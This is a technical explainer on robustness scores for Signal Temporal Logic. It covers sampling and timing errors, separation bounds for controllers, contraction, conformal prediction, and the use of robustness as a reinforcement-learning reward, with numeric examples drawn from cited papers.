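For "always", the smooth score underestimates the true robustness, so a positive score still guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula, but a satisfying signal can get a negative score. A constant signal at 0.2 satisfies "always s ≥ 0" over ten steps, yet with smoothing parameter β = 10 its smooth score is 0.2 − ln(10)/10, or about −0.03.

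Unlike the average-based score, a smooth score can be corrected to give a radius. Changing every input by at most δ changes a smooth minimum or maximum by at most δ, so the second property of ρ still holds. The correction subtracts the largest possible overestimate, which is ln(m)/β for a single "eventually". If the result is positive and the predicates are distances, it is a valid radius. In a nested formula with negations only on predicates, each maximum inside another adds its own error.

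In *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, Jeannin, Chen and colleagues give general conditions under which a score is positive only for satisfying signals and negative only for violating ones. The conditions allow sums in place of some maxima and products in place of some minima. They are loose enough to allow a score that gives every satisfied predicate the value 100, however close the signal is to violating it.

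Jeannin and colleagues compare such scores by how quickly they help a search find a violation. On a simulated robot path, the search took 55 iterations with the standard score, 63 with an additive one and 178 with the constant one. In a projectile test, it took 26 iterations with either the standard or the additive score and 127 with the constant one. A score without a radius can thus be nearly as useful for finding failures as one with a radius, and the same may be true of scores used as rewards in training.

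An engineer can optimise a controller with an average or a smooth approximation, then compute the standard ρ, with distance-based predicates, on the resulting trajectory. This takes little extra computation, and the standard ρ is the value to report as a margin.

### Between the samples

In the running example, time advances in steps and nothing happens between them, but a physical signal can change between samples. Suppose a robot drives along a line at 2 m/s and records its position every half second, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. It must stay at least 0.2 m away from a post at 1.5 m. The nearest recorded positions are 0.5 m from the post, so the margin computed from the samples is 0.3 m, even though the robot has driven through the post.

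To rule this out, Fainekos and Pappas assume a bound E on how far the signal can move in a given time, so that its values at any two times t and t′ differ by at most E(|t − t′|). For a signal that changes at a rate of at most K, E(Δ) = KΔ is such a bound. Let Δτ be the longest gap between samples. If the sampled ρ exceeds E(Δτ), and the time windows meet certain conditions, the continuous signal satisfies the formula. For the robot, E(0.5) is 1 m, well above the recorded margin of 0.3 m, so the result gives no guarantee.

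The window conditions deal with events near the windows' edges. Before computing ρ, one shortens each "eventually" window by Δτ at both ends and lengthens each "always" window by the same amount. It is enough for Δτ to be less than a third of the shortest original window. The recording must also run beyond the last moment the adjusted formula refers to.

Without such conditions, a signal can appear perfectly safe only because samples are missing. Fainekos and Pappas consider the formula "always[2.2, 4.2] p" on a signal that lasts 2.4 time units and is sampled every 0.5. The last sample is at 2.0, so the window contains no samples and the formula counts as true. The sampled ρ is infinite because the minimum of an empty list is infinity by convention.

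In one of the paper's worked examples, the signal is sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its slope never exceeds 3, so it can change by at most E(0.2) = 0.6 between samples. The requirement is that whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it falls to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. The sampled ρ is about 0.743, which is above 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the requirement. If the samples were 0.25 apart and ρ stayed the same, E would be 0.75 and the test would be inconclusive.

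Another example adds noise of up to 0.1 to the same signal. Two values can then differ by an extra 0.2, however close in time they are, so E(Δ) = 3Δ + 0.2. No sampling rate could bring E below 0.2. With samples 0.5 apart, E = 1.7. The sampled ρ for a looser requirement is about 1.737, which is larger than E, so the requirement passes.

Passing this test determines whether the recorded signal satisfies the formula, but not how much margin the continuous signal has. To bound that margin, Fainekos and Pappas require evenly spaced samples that fall on the ends of every time window, and a version of "until" that includes the final instant. The continuous ρ then lies within E(Δτ) of the sampled ρ. They apply this bound to a feedback system with a limited actuator, whose output must enter the band from −0.25 to 0.25 between 6 and 8 seconds after the start and stay there for 10 seconds. With samples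 every 0.01 seconds, the sampled ρ is about 0.238 and E is about 0.049, so the continuous signal has a margin of at least 0.189.

### Errors in timing

Suppose a valve signal is 0 until t = 1 second and 1 from then on. If the valve opens late, the sup distance between the original and delayed signals is 1, the full height of the step, whether the delay is 0.01 seconds or ten minutes.

Consider the requirements "x reaches 0.6 at some time within 2 seconds" and "x is at least 0.6 at every time from 1 to 2 seconds". The original signal has ρ = 0.4 for both. The delayed signal still meets the first with ρ = 0.4 but violates the second with ρ = −0.6. The theorem covers neither case because the sup distance exceeds the margin. The equal margins also do not show that the second requirement is far more sensitive to delay.

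Fainekos and Pappas compared only signals with the same time stamps and left robustness to timing as an open problem. Donzé and Maler proposed a separate score for timing robustness in 2010. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea in two forms. Synchronous temporal robustness measures how far the truth value of the whole formula can shift in time before the verdict changes. The asynchronous form lets the formula's predicates shift by different amounts, and its magnitude never exceeds that of the synchronous form.

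The difference matters when several machines must coordinate. Suppose robot A is in a room from 10 to 20 seconds and robot B from 18 to 30 seconds, and they must be there together at some moment in the first minute. If both run late by the same amount, they still meet in time for delays of up to 42 seconds. If each may be early or late independently, the meeting is guaranteed only for errors of up to 1 second. At that limit, A could leave at 19 seconds just as B arrives, and with larger errors they could miss each other.

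The Skorokhod distance combines timing and value in one number. It allows a retiming r, a continuous and strictly increasing map of the time axis onto itself, before comparing values:

d_S(x, y) = inf over r of max( sup over t of |r(t) − t|, sup over t of ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ).

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest remaining gap in value. For the late valve, a retiming that moves t = 1 to t = 1.01 makes the values match exactly, so the distance is 0.01. A retiming may stretch one part of the signal and squeeze another, but it must keep events in order. As with mixed predicates, someone has to choose how many units of the state count as much as one second.

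*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves that if one signal satisfies a formula, any signal close to it in Skorokhod distance satisfies a slightly relaxed formula. The late valve violates "at least 0.6 from 1 to 2 seconds" but satisfies "at least 0.59 from 1.01 to 1.99 seconds". When a formula limits the time between two events, the relaxation doubles, because one event may come early and the other late. A small Skorokhod distance guarantees a small change in ρ for the original formula only if the signal's rate of change is bounded, and a step's is not.

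Engineers can also compute separate margins for errors in value and errors in timing. The planner in *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) raises predicate thresholds to gain a value margin and extends time intervals to gain a timing margin. Each margin assumes that there are no errors of the other kind.

Suppose a signal rises by 1 per step, so that x(t) = t, and must be at least 6 at step 10. Its value there is 10, so it can drop by 4 if it is on time, or be 4 steps late if its values are otherwise exact. It cannot do both, because its value at step 10 would then be 2. The drop and the delay in steps can add up to at most 4, so the largest allowed combinations of drop and delay, with whole-number drops, are (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4).

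Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, define spatiotemporal robustness as a set of pairs (ΔX, ΔT). A pair is admissible if the signal satisfies the formula under every combination of a value change of at most ΔX and a time shift of at most ΔT, where each component of the state can shift by a different amount. The set, called a Pareto set, contains the admissible pairs in which neither number can grow without the other shrinking.

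Computing the exact set is hard for most formulas, so Schön and Lindemann build a smaller, safe one, starting with the predicates. For a signed-distance predicate, they use the lowest score over all time shifts of up to ΔT as the safe ΔX. Then, for each ΔT, they give an "and" or "always" the smallest ΔX among its parts, and an "or" or "eventually" the largest. With ΔT = 0, this reduces to the ordinary ρ.

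They test the method on a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet that must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor by step 581, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet between steps 1,349 and 1,649. The climb limits how far the jet's position may deviate for time shifts below 30 steps, and the threat corridor limits it for shifts of 30 steps or more. The ordinary margin would identify only the climb as critical, so an engineer who relied on it and expected long delays would protect the wrong part of the flight.

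The trade-off between time shift and tolerable position error can have different shapes even in one scene. In a recording from the Waymo Open Dataset, a vehicle passes a crossing just before a pedestrian steps onto it, and the two must stay at least 1 m apart. With both moving, the tolerable position error falls almost in a straight line as the time shift grows. When Schön and Lindemann fix the pedestrian on the pavement and shift only the vehicle, the trade-off follows a curve.

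## Does the margin describe a signal or a controller?

The robustness value is a function of a formula and a signal, but an engineer who reports a margin usually wants to conclude that a controller will still meet the requirement when a motor pushes a little too hard or a gust arrives. Some researchers view the margin as a fact about one signal that by itself implies nothing about the controller. Others view it as part of an argument about the controller that also requires a bound on how far the system's trajectories can spread.

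### The case that it describes only a signal

The theorem guarantees that every signal less than ρ(x) away from x satisfies the formula. A claim about a controller is that every disturbance of a certain size results in a trajectory that satisfies the formula. The theorem implies this claim only if all those trajectories are less than ρ(x) away from x. Whether they are depends on the dynamics and the policy, so it can't be determined from x and the formula alone.

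Suppose two controllers produce exactly the same trajectory in an undisturbed run. Their robustness values are then equal, and so are any other scores computed from that trajectory alone, such as timing margins or average-based scores. These scores are equal even if a gust would ruin one controller's run and leave the other's almost unchanged.

*Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction* (Akella and Ames, 2021) gives a small example. A point starts at the centre of a square and must come within 0.1 of a goal within 2 seconds. The controller achieves ρ = 0.09, out of a possible 0.1. When a disturbance is added to the dynamics, the point misses the goal, and Akella and Ames conclude that the controller is "not as robust as once claimed". The theorem still holds, because the disturbed trajectory must have strayed from the undisturbed one by at least 0.09 at some time. The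 mistake was to infer from ρ = 0.09 that the controller would keep the deviation below 0.09.

Some researchers therefore define robustness separately for the controller. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that STL satisfaction is a property of a single trajectory. They define a policy's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which every trajectory has ρ of at least 0. A deviation can be wind, a changed mass, a sensor error or a steering error. The definition uses the sign of ρ on the deviated trajectories, but not its size on the original one.

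Planning methods also assign the score to a signal. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the usual task as finding a sequence of signal values that maximises ρ and respects the dynamics. In their own problems, which send teams of robots to regions of a map, ρ counts robots beyond the number required. A plan with ρ = 1 has one robot to spare, but the score does not depend on what the others would do if two broke down. Smith and Leahy note that a fast enough planner could run inside the control loop and replan after a disturbance. The original plan's ρ does not measure how well that replanning would respond.

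### The case that it describes a controller too

Fainekos and Pappas intended the margin to be used with a bound on how far a system's signals can deviate from the nominal one. In the introduction to their 2009 paper, they suppose that the signals stay within some distance of the nominal signal under small changes in the initial conditions or bounded disturbances. If the nominal signal's robustness exceeds that distance, all of the system's signals satisfy the specification.

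Write x for the reference trajectory and d for the separation bound, an upper limit on the sup distance between x and any trajectory y that the changed system can produce. The inequality from the theorem's proof then gives

ρ(y) ≥ ρ(x) − d,

so if ρ(x) is greater than d, every such y satisfies the formula. One simulation can thus settle the verdict for infinitely many trajectories.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Systems* (Rajhans, 2008) presents a version from Fainekos's dissertation that uses a bisimulation function V(x₁, x₂). This function is at least as large as the distance between the outputs of two states, and it never increases as the two trajectories evolve. Its value at the two initial states therefore bounds the distance between the outputs for the whole run. If this bound is smaller than |ρ| for either trajectory, both have the same verdict. For a stable linear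 system, one can find a suitable V by solving a standard optimisation problem.

The two views are logically compatible, because the first is consistent with the inequality above and the second does not require d to come from ρ. Their defenders disagree about how often anyone can obtain a useful d, especially when the policy is a neural network.

### How far apart trajectories can drift

In discrete time, let F be the closed loop, so that the reference follows x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The disturbed system follows y(t+1) = F(y(t)) + w(t), where the disturbance w(t) has size at most ε. Suppose that one step of F multiplies the distance between two states by at most q. If e(t) is the distance between x(t) and y(t), then

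e(t+1) ≤ q e(t) + ε.

The first term is the old separation after F has stretched or shrunk it, and the second is the new disturbance. If both trajectories start at the same state, e(0) = 0, and the next bounds are ε, then qε + ε, then q²ε + qε + ε. In general,

e(t) ≤ ε (1 + q + q² + ⋯ + q^(t−1)) = ε (1 − q^t)/(1 − q) when q is not 1.

If q is below 1, the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − q), however long the run. With q = 0.5 the limit is 2ε. At 2ε, each step halves the separation to ε and the disturbance adds ε back. With q = 1 the sum is tε. With q above 1 it grows exponentially, because the system amplifies earlier errors at every step.

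The number q only has to hold for the states that the two trajectories visit. Finding those states requires the error bound, which itself depends on q, but induction avoids this circularity when q is below 1. Suppose q is valid throughout the tube of radius ε/(1 − q) around the reference. If y(t) is in the tube, then e(t+1) is at most qε/(1 − q) + ε = ε/(1 − q), so y(t+1) is also in the tube, and a trajectory that starts there stays there.

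In continuous time, suppose that the closed loop is dx/dt = f(x) and that a disturbance of size at most δ adds to the rate of change. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f. The disturbance can contribute at most δt to the separation by time t, and the dynamics can enlarge the existing separation at a rate of at most L. Akella and Ames use Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities whose growth depends on their own size, to obtain

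e(t) ≤ δ t e^(Lt).

For a requirement that spans b seconds and uses distance-based predicates, a margin ρ then certifies disturbances up to ρ/(b e^(Lb)). They apply this to a simulated Segway that must come close to upright rest within 2 seconds. Its lowest margin over the initial states they consider is 0.2, and they assume that L is at most 1. With L = 1, the divisor is 2e², or about 14.8, so the margin certifies disturbances of only about 0.01. A slightly sharper form of the inequality, with (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) on the right, would raise this to about 0.03. Over 10 seconds, the divisor in the original form would be about 220,000.

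Much of that pessimism comes from L, which limits how fast two trajectories can separate but does not indicate whether they are approaching each other. For example, the system dx/dt = −x has L = 1, so the Grönwall bound allows a separation to grow like e^t, although every separation shrinks like e^(−t).

A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories move towards each other at a known rate c. Without disturbances, the distance between them is then at most e^(−ct) times its initial value. A disturbance pushes the trajectories apart at a rate of at most δ while contraction pulls them together at a rate of at least c e(t), so for trajectories with the same initial state

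e(t) ≤ (δ/c)(1 − e^(−ct)) ≤ δ/c.

This is the continuous-time counterpart of the case q < 1. With c = 1, a margin of 0.2 over 2 seconds would certify disturbances up to about 0.23, about 17 times the Grönwall figure for the same margin. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) recommends the property partly because it gives an explicit bound of this kind even when the target trajectory changes over time.

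Many useful systems contract only in a weighted distance. For example, an error in a swinging arm's position can turn into a larger error in speed before both shrink, so the ordinary distance may rise at first even though the weighted distance keeps falling. If the weights in the squared distance lie between a and b, the bounds for the ordinary distance are larger by a factor of √(b/a).

### Two controllers with the same trajectory and the same margin

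In the running example, the policy u = −0.7x takes the actions −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on. Suppose a second controller replays these actions in order, regardless of the state. Starting from the same x(0) = 1, it produces the same trajectory, so both controllers have a margin of 1 for "always |x| at most 2 for 20 steps".

If the motor adds an error of ε to every action, the state is too high after the first step. Under feedback, the policy's next action is therefore lower, which removes part of the error, and the separation follows e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + ε. Under replay, the next action doesn't change, so the system's own growth factor of 1.2 multiplies the error, and the separation follows e(t+1) = 1.2e(t) + ε.

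| Step | Separation under feedback | Separation under replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε |
| 2 | 1.5ε | 2.2ε |
| 5 | 1.94ε | 7.4ε |
| 10 | 2.00ε | 26.0ε |
| 15 | 2.00ε | 72.0ε |
| 20 | 2.00ε | 186.7ε |

The separation bound over the 20 steps is 2ε for feedback and about 187ε for replay. A margin of 1 therefore certifies action errors below 0.5 for feedback and below about 0.0054 for replay. The same bounds hold if the error varies from step to step, as long as its size never exceeds ε.

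With ε = 0.02, the feedback trajectory stays within 0.04 of the reference and keeps its full margin of 1, because its first state is still the closest to the limit. The replayed trajectory passes 2 at step 17. Rounding the actions stored for replay to two decimal places introduces errors of at most 0.005, just inside the certified range, but rounding to one decimal place allows errors of up to 0.05, almost ten times the certified maximum.

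The certified error limits are about half of the true ones. Feedback satisfies the requirement for constant errors up to about 1, and replay does so up to about 0.011. The theorem compares the smallest margin with the largest separation, which occur at different times in this example. The reference is closest to the limit at step 0, when the separation is zero. At step 20, when the separation is largest, the reference is almost 2 away from the limit.

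Engineers seldom replay planned actions without feedback where disturbances matter, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of statistical methods for verifying learned systems. But a planned trajectory often comes with a planned sequence of actions, and its margin is the same whether or not anyone adds feedback.

### Tightening the formula instead

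One can also build the separation bound d into the formula by shrinking by d the set of states where each predicate is true, then checking whether the reference trajectory satisfies the tightened formula. In the running example, "|x| at most 2" becomes "|x| at most 2 − d". On the reference trajectory, |x| never exceeds 1, so the trajectory passes if d is at most 1.

When the predicates are signed distances and the formula contains no negation, this is the same test as before. Tightening lowers every predicate's score by d. Taking minima and maxima preserves this shift, so the reference's robustness falls from ρ to ρ − d, which is positive exactly when ρ > d.

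Shrinking a set inside a "not" loosens the requirement. If a robot must not be in an obstacle, for example, shrinking the obstacle lets the robot come closer. To tighten the requirement instead, one first rewrites the formula without negations, here as "be in the free space", and then shrinks the free space, which enlarges the obstacle.

*Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction on the formula that the method works for all the STL operators. If each tightened predicate guarantees the original one for every trajectory in the tube, then any formula built from the tightened predicates guarantees the original formula for those trajectories too. For example, the same moment that satisfies a tightened "eventually" also satisfies the original.

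Tightening lets the tube's width vary over time. In the running example, one can shrink the interval at each step by the largest separation possible at that step. For feedback with ε = 0.8, the uniform bound is 1.6, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the simple test fails. But the separations at steps 0 to 3 are at most 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and the reference's distances from the limit are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The tube fits at these and all later steps, so the requirement holds. The same calculation gives the limits of about 1 and 0.011 for the two controllers. The tube's width can also vary by direction, which is why Ma and colleagues use ellipsoids.

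If the tube is too wide, the tightened goal region is empty. A goal region of radius 0.1, like the one in Akella and Ames's example, disappears once d exceeds 0.1. Ma and colleagues warn that when planned actions are played back without feedback, deviations accumulate and the tube widens until the tightened problem has no solution. Their controller adds a correction to the planned action based on how far the state is from the plan. They design the correction to make the closed loop contracting.

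Here the disturbances are random and unbounded, so the tube contains the whole trajectory only with a chosen probability, such as 99.99%. The original formula then holds with at least that probability. In the experiments, a four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials. A robot with a 1% failure rate would have about a 60% chance of doing the same, so support for a figure like 99.99% has to come from the proof and the noise model.

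### Obtaining the bound for a learned policy

For a linear policy such as u = −0.7x, q is easy to find. For a neural network, q depends on how steeply the network's output changes at every state in the tube and on how the dynamics respond. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to compute the exact tolerance of a black-box reinforcement learning policy in a random environment, because one would have to rule out a violating trajectory for every deviation. They instead search for small deviations that cause a violation. Such a search can refute a claimed tolerance, but finding no violation doesn't establish a separation bound.

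In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) make the bound part of the training by training a policy network together with a second network that defines the weighted distance. The training loss reaches zero only when a calculation proves that the closed loop contracts throughout a chosen region. The calculation bounds the networks' outputs over whole sets of states at once, so the proof does not depend on sampling. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region includes positions up to 10 metres from the origin along each axis and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

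To follow a planned trajectory x′(t) with planned actions u′(t), the quadrotor uses

u = π(x) − π(x′(t)) + u′(t),

where π is the learned policy. On the planned trajectory the first two terms cancel, and the quadrotor applies exactly the planned actions. Off it, their difference supplies the correction that replay lacks.

The contraction rate is 0.1 per second and the weights lie between 1 and 50, so the ordinary distance between two trajectories could first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. The guaranteed bound takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial separation. Under a lasting disturbance of size δ, the bound is about 71δ, so a margin of 1 would certify only disturbances below about 0.014. The quadrotor may deviate much less than these bounds allow, but a proof of contraction does not automatically give a small d.

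The result also assumes a known model and a tube that stays inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues defer to future work how to guarantee that trajectories stay in the region and how to respect the motors' limits. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and the controller brought them back, but the proof does not cover trajectories that leave.

Without a usable model, an engineer can estimate d from experiments. Conformal prediction, the subject of the survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, uses past errors to set an upper limit for the next one. Suppose the engineer runs the system 99 times under realistic disturbances, records each run's sup distance from the reference and sorts the results. If d is the 95th smallest, a new run will stay within d of the reference with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for K runs and a failure probability p,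 d is the value in place (K + 1)(1 − p), rounded up. For p = 5%, the method gives no finite bound with fewer than 19 runs, because that place is beyond the end of the list.

This works for any policy, however opaque, but only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Runs in light wind give no bound for strong wind. The 95% is also an average over the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. An engineer who cares about only one formula could apply the same rule directly to the robustness values of the 99 runs, without a reference trajectory, but d can be reused for other formulas about the same task.

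The second view is therefore well justified for policies that engineers design to have a bound, and it has statistical support for policies that they can test many times in the intended conditions. For a finished network that must work in conditions nobody can model or sample, there is usually no d to compare with the margin, so the first view accurately describes what the margin establishes.

### Noise in the record and noise in the sensor

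The word "noise" can make it unclear whether a claim is about a signal or a controller. Fainekos and Pappas show that noise can make a barely satisfied requirement fail, but they add the noise to a finished signal, so no system reacts to it. The same is true of noise in a recording, because the run has already taken place.

Noise in a sensor that feeds the policy changes the run. In the running example, a reading of x + n produces the action −0.7(x + n), which is off by 0.7n. If the noise never exceeds ν, the separation satisfies e(t+1) ≤ 0.5e(t) + 0.7ν and can reach 1.4ν. A margin of 1 in a noise-free simulation therefore guarantees that a noisy run meets the requirement if sensor noise stays below about 0.71, but recording noise only has to stay below the recorded margin. An experiment can have both kinds of noise. If ν = 0.5 and the log stores the readings that the policy used, a recorded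 margin above 0.5 proves that this run met the requirement. To predict from a noise-free simulation that a noisy run will meet it, we need a margin above 0.7.

Sensor noise does not affect replay, because replay never uses the sensor. Its effect on a feedback policy depends on how strongly the policy responds to the sensor reading. Under the policy u = −kx, the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − k at each step. The table gives bounds on the separation for four values of k, each with a margin of 1 from x(0) = 1.

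| k | Factor 1.2 − k | Separation from action errors of size ε | Separation from sensor noise of size ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | at most 10ε | at most 3ν |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | at most 2ε | at most 1.4ν |
| 1.2 | 0 | at most ε | at most 1.2ν |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | at most 5ε | at most 10ν |

The weak policy, with k = 0.3, corrects errors slowly, so action errors build up, but it passes on little of the sensor's noise. The policy with k = 2 overcorrects, and it handles action errors better than the weak policy but sensor noise worse. Under the k = 2 policy, sensor noise of 0.3 that alternates in sign can push the state past 2 by step 4. Someone who treated that noise as an error in the record would compare 0.3 with the margin of 1 and wrongly conclude that the requirement would still hold.

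## The case for training policies towards larger margins

Engineers also use ρ as a training objective, and the argument for doing so does not depend on a proof about the finished controller. Suppose disturbances push a policy's trajectory away from its undisturbed path by 0.3 or more in 10% of runs, and by 0.6 or more in 1%. With a margin of 0.3, the theorem guarantees success in at least 90% of runs. If training raises the margin to 0.6, the guarantee rises to at least 99%. A larger margin helps whatever the disturbances are, even if nobody knows these percentages, provided that training does not also make the trajectory easier to push off course.

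### Turning ρ into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a reward after each action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hand-written rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing the intended task. Manganaris and colleagues give this as one reason to train from formal specifications. A reward based on ρ comes directly from the specification.

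However, ρ scores a whole trajectory, so a 20-step requirement has no final score until step 20. The simplest solution is to give a reward of ρ at the end of the episode and nothing before. The algorithm must then infer from a single number which of the 20 actions helped.

The best action can also depend on more than the current state. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones et al., 2016) considers the requirement "eventually x above 3" when x is 2. With one step left, the policy must raise x at once, but with plenty of time left it may lower x first. If x must also stay above 3 for several steps, the best action depends on how long x has been there. The paper therefore uses the last τ states as the policy's input, where τ is the time span of the inner formula. The number of possible histories grows quickly with τ. On a grid of 36 cells,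 there are up to 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, histories of length 4.

Aksaray and colleagues approximate the objective by a sum over time steps so that they can provide a reward after every action. For example, maximizing the smooth maximum is equivalent to maximizing the sum inside its logarithm, e^(βa₁) + ⋯ + e^(βa_m), and each term of that sum can serve as the reward for one step. When outcomes are random, though, the expected sum and the expected ρ can rank policies differently.

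The score of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' scores, so it doesn't rise when a learning algorithm or other optimiser improves any part but the worst. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. It proves that no replacement for the minimum can have all of the following properties: its sign shows whether the "and" is satisfied, it returns ρ when every part scores ρ, and it is smooth everywhere.

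The proof starts with two parts that both score 0. If only one of them rises, the combined score must stay at 0, because it changes sign there. The combined score therefore has zero slope when either part changes alone, and if it is smooth, it must also have zero slope when both rise together. But raising both parts to ε must raise the combined score to ε, which is a contradiction. Reward designers therefore have to give up one of these properties, at least at some points.

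### Expected robustness and the probability of success

In a random environment, a policy produces a different trajectory on each run. One can train it to maximise either the expected value of ρ or the probability that ρ is positive. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares these objectives on a simulated robot that moves between grid cells with some error in its heading.

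In an easy task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a short time. After 300 training episodes, the policy trained on expected robustness and the policy trained on the probability of success both succeeded in all their test runs, with mean ρ of 0.26 and 0.23 respectively. A harder task required the robot to visit a blue and a green region every 4 time units. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on expected robustness always succeeded, with a mean ρ of 0.11, while the policy trained on the probability of success never did, with a mean ρ of −0.64.

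Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A run that almost satisfies the formula earns nothing under the probability objective, so the algorithm searches at random until it succeeds. Under the robustness objective, a near miss scores higher than a bad failure, which guides the search. With unlimited training, the probability objective would do at least as well on success rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ρ speeds up learning, but it doesn't show how the policies handle new disturbances because it tested both only under their training conditions.

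The paper also states that, for "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness has the highest probability of success if three conditions hold. First, each state of the model, which is a short history of grid cells, must determine whether the inner formula holds. Second, robustness must have upper and lower bounds. Third, a state closer to the satisfying set, or deeper inside it, must be at least as likely to score above any given threshold.

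The proof shows that expected robustness increases with the success probability p when everything else is fixed, and concludes that the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest p. But policies can also differ in how large their margins are when they satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot has time to reach only one of two goal regions. If it heads for the small one, it always succeeds, with ρ = 0.1. If it heads for the large one, it succeeds in 90% of runs, with ρ = 1, and fails in the rest, with ρ = −0.5. Mean robustness is 0.1 for the small region and 0.85 for the large one, so maximising the mean lowers the success rate from 100% to 90%. The three conditions allow this case, so they do not imply the conclusion.

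### Three recent methods

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) rewards the policy throughout the trajectory instead of only at the end. It replaces "reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps" with a timetable, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and gives the policy this timetable as an input. The reward at each step depends on the distance from the current subgoal, with bonuses for completing subgoals and penalties for entering forbidden regions. The full trajectory's ρ is included only in the last step's reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how well each timetable will work, and the method uses these estimates to choose among them.

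The experiments cover five simulated systems, with ten formulas each. TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of runs on a quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, where most competing methods stayed below 10%. On a simple point robot, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs, compared with 84.1% for the history-based method of Aksaray and colleagues.

Meng and colleagues also trained the point robot with parts of the reward removed. With ρ as the only reward, the success rate was 11.7%. Adding the penalty for forbidden regions raised it to 46.9%, and then adding the distance term raised it to 84.6%. The complete method reached 89.0%. For long tasks, ρ alone was a poor training signal, and most of the success came from more frequent rewards. They tested the policies from 512 sampled initial states with the same dynamics as in training, and measured success rates rather than margins.

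*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles history with an automaton, a set of modes with rules for moving between them. The automaton tracks which parts of the formula the run has completed and how much time remains for the others. The policy takes this record as input along with the state, and receives reward while the automaton is in an accepting mode.

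The paper makes the reward depend on the margin by calculating it as if there were noise. In its worked example, a state on the boundary of the target region counts as 50% inside, a state 0.1 inside the boundary counts as 60%, and a state at least 0.5 inside counts as 100%. The reward therefore favours larger margins up to 0.5 but gives nothing extra beyond that.

On five simulated control tasks, the policy had to move a position signal above 3 and then below −3, while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The reward-machine policies satisfied the harder version in all or nearly all runs. Policies that used ρ as their reward and had a record of past observations did much worse on the harder version than on the easier one.

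Bozkurt and colleagues also trained a variant without the imagined noise, in which each condition is either true or false. The two variants had similar success rates, but the one with noise usually had a higher ρ. Comparing them under changed conditions would be a good way to test whether larger margins help there. The experiments did not include this test, because the noise exists only in the reward calculation and the evaluation used the training environments.

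*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the requirement into the policy. For a task such as "reach region 1 within 2 seconds", it defines a set that contains the region and shrinks to match it by the deadline. The network's last layer solves a small optimisation problem at every step and adjusts the action so the state stays in the set. This guarantees satisfaction in continuous time as long as the optimisation problem has a solution. Training maximises the mean robustness over sampled initial states, minus a penalty for large actions.

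In a navigation task with two goals and two obstacles, mean robustness reached about 0.45 with fixed barrier settings, 0.6 with settings that varied during the run, and 0.7 when the training objective also rewarded keeping the optimisation problem solvable. These scores are not distances, because they mix the minimum with an average and the obstacle predicates are not signed distances. All runs used the known dynamics and started in the same region as the training runs. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained only on robustness may fail from initial conditions it has not seen.

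### Comparisons under disturbance

Direct comparisons of high-margin and low-margin policies under disturbance are rare. The closest is by Mehdipour and colleagues, who optimised one sequence of actions for a smooth approximation of ρ and another for their average-based score. They then added random noise to the actions in 100 simulations. The sequence optimised for ρ failed in 58% of the simulations, and the sequence optimised for the average-based score failed in 41%.

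If each sequence had 100 runs, a gap of 17 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap suggests that maximising ρ is not always the best way to withstand noise, although an optimiser that uses an approximation may not find the largest true margin. The experiment also compares two objectives rather than two margins, and it tests fixed action sequences rather than policies that react to the state.

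A better experiment would be to train several policies to different margins on the same task and measure how large a disturbance each can withstand. For a known system, the optimisation method of Akella and Ames could measure this. If policies with larger margins consistently withstood larger disturbances, the case for training on ρ would no longer depend on the assumption that training leaves the separation unchanged.

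### Averages that hide failures

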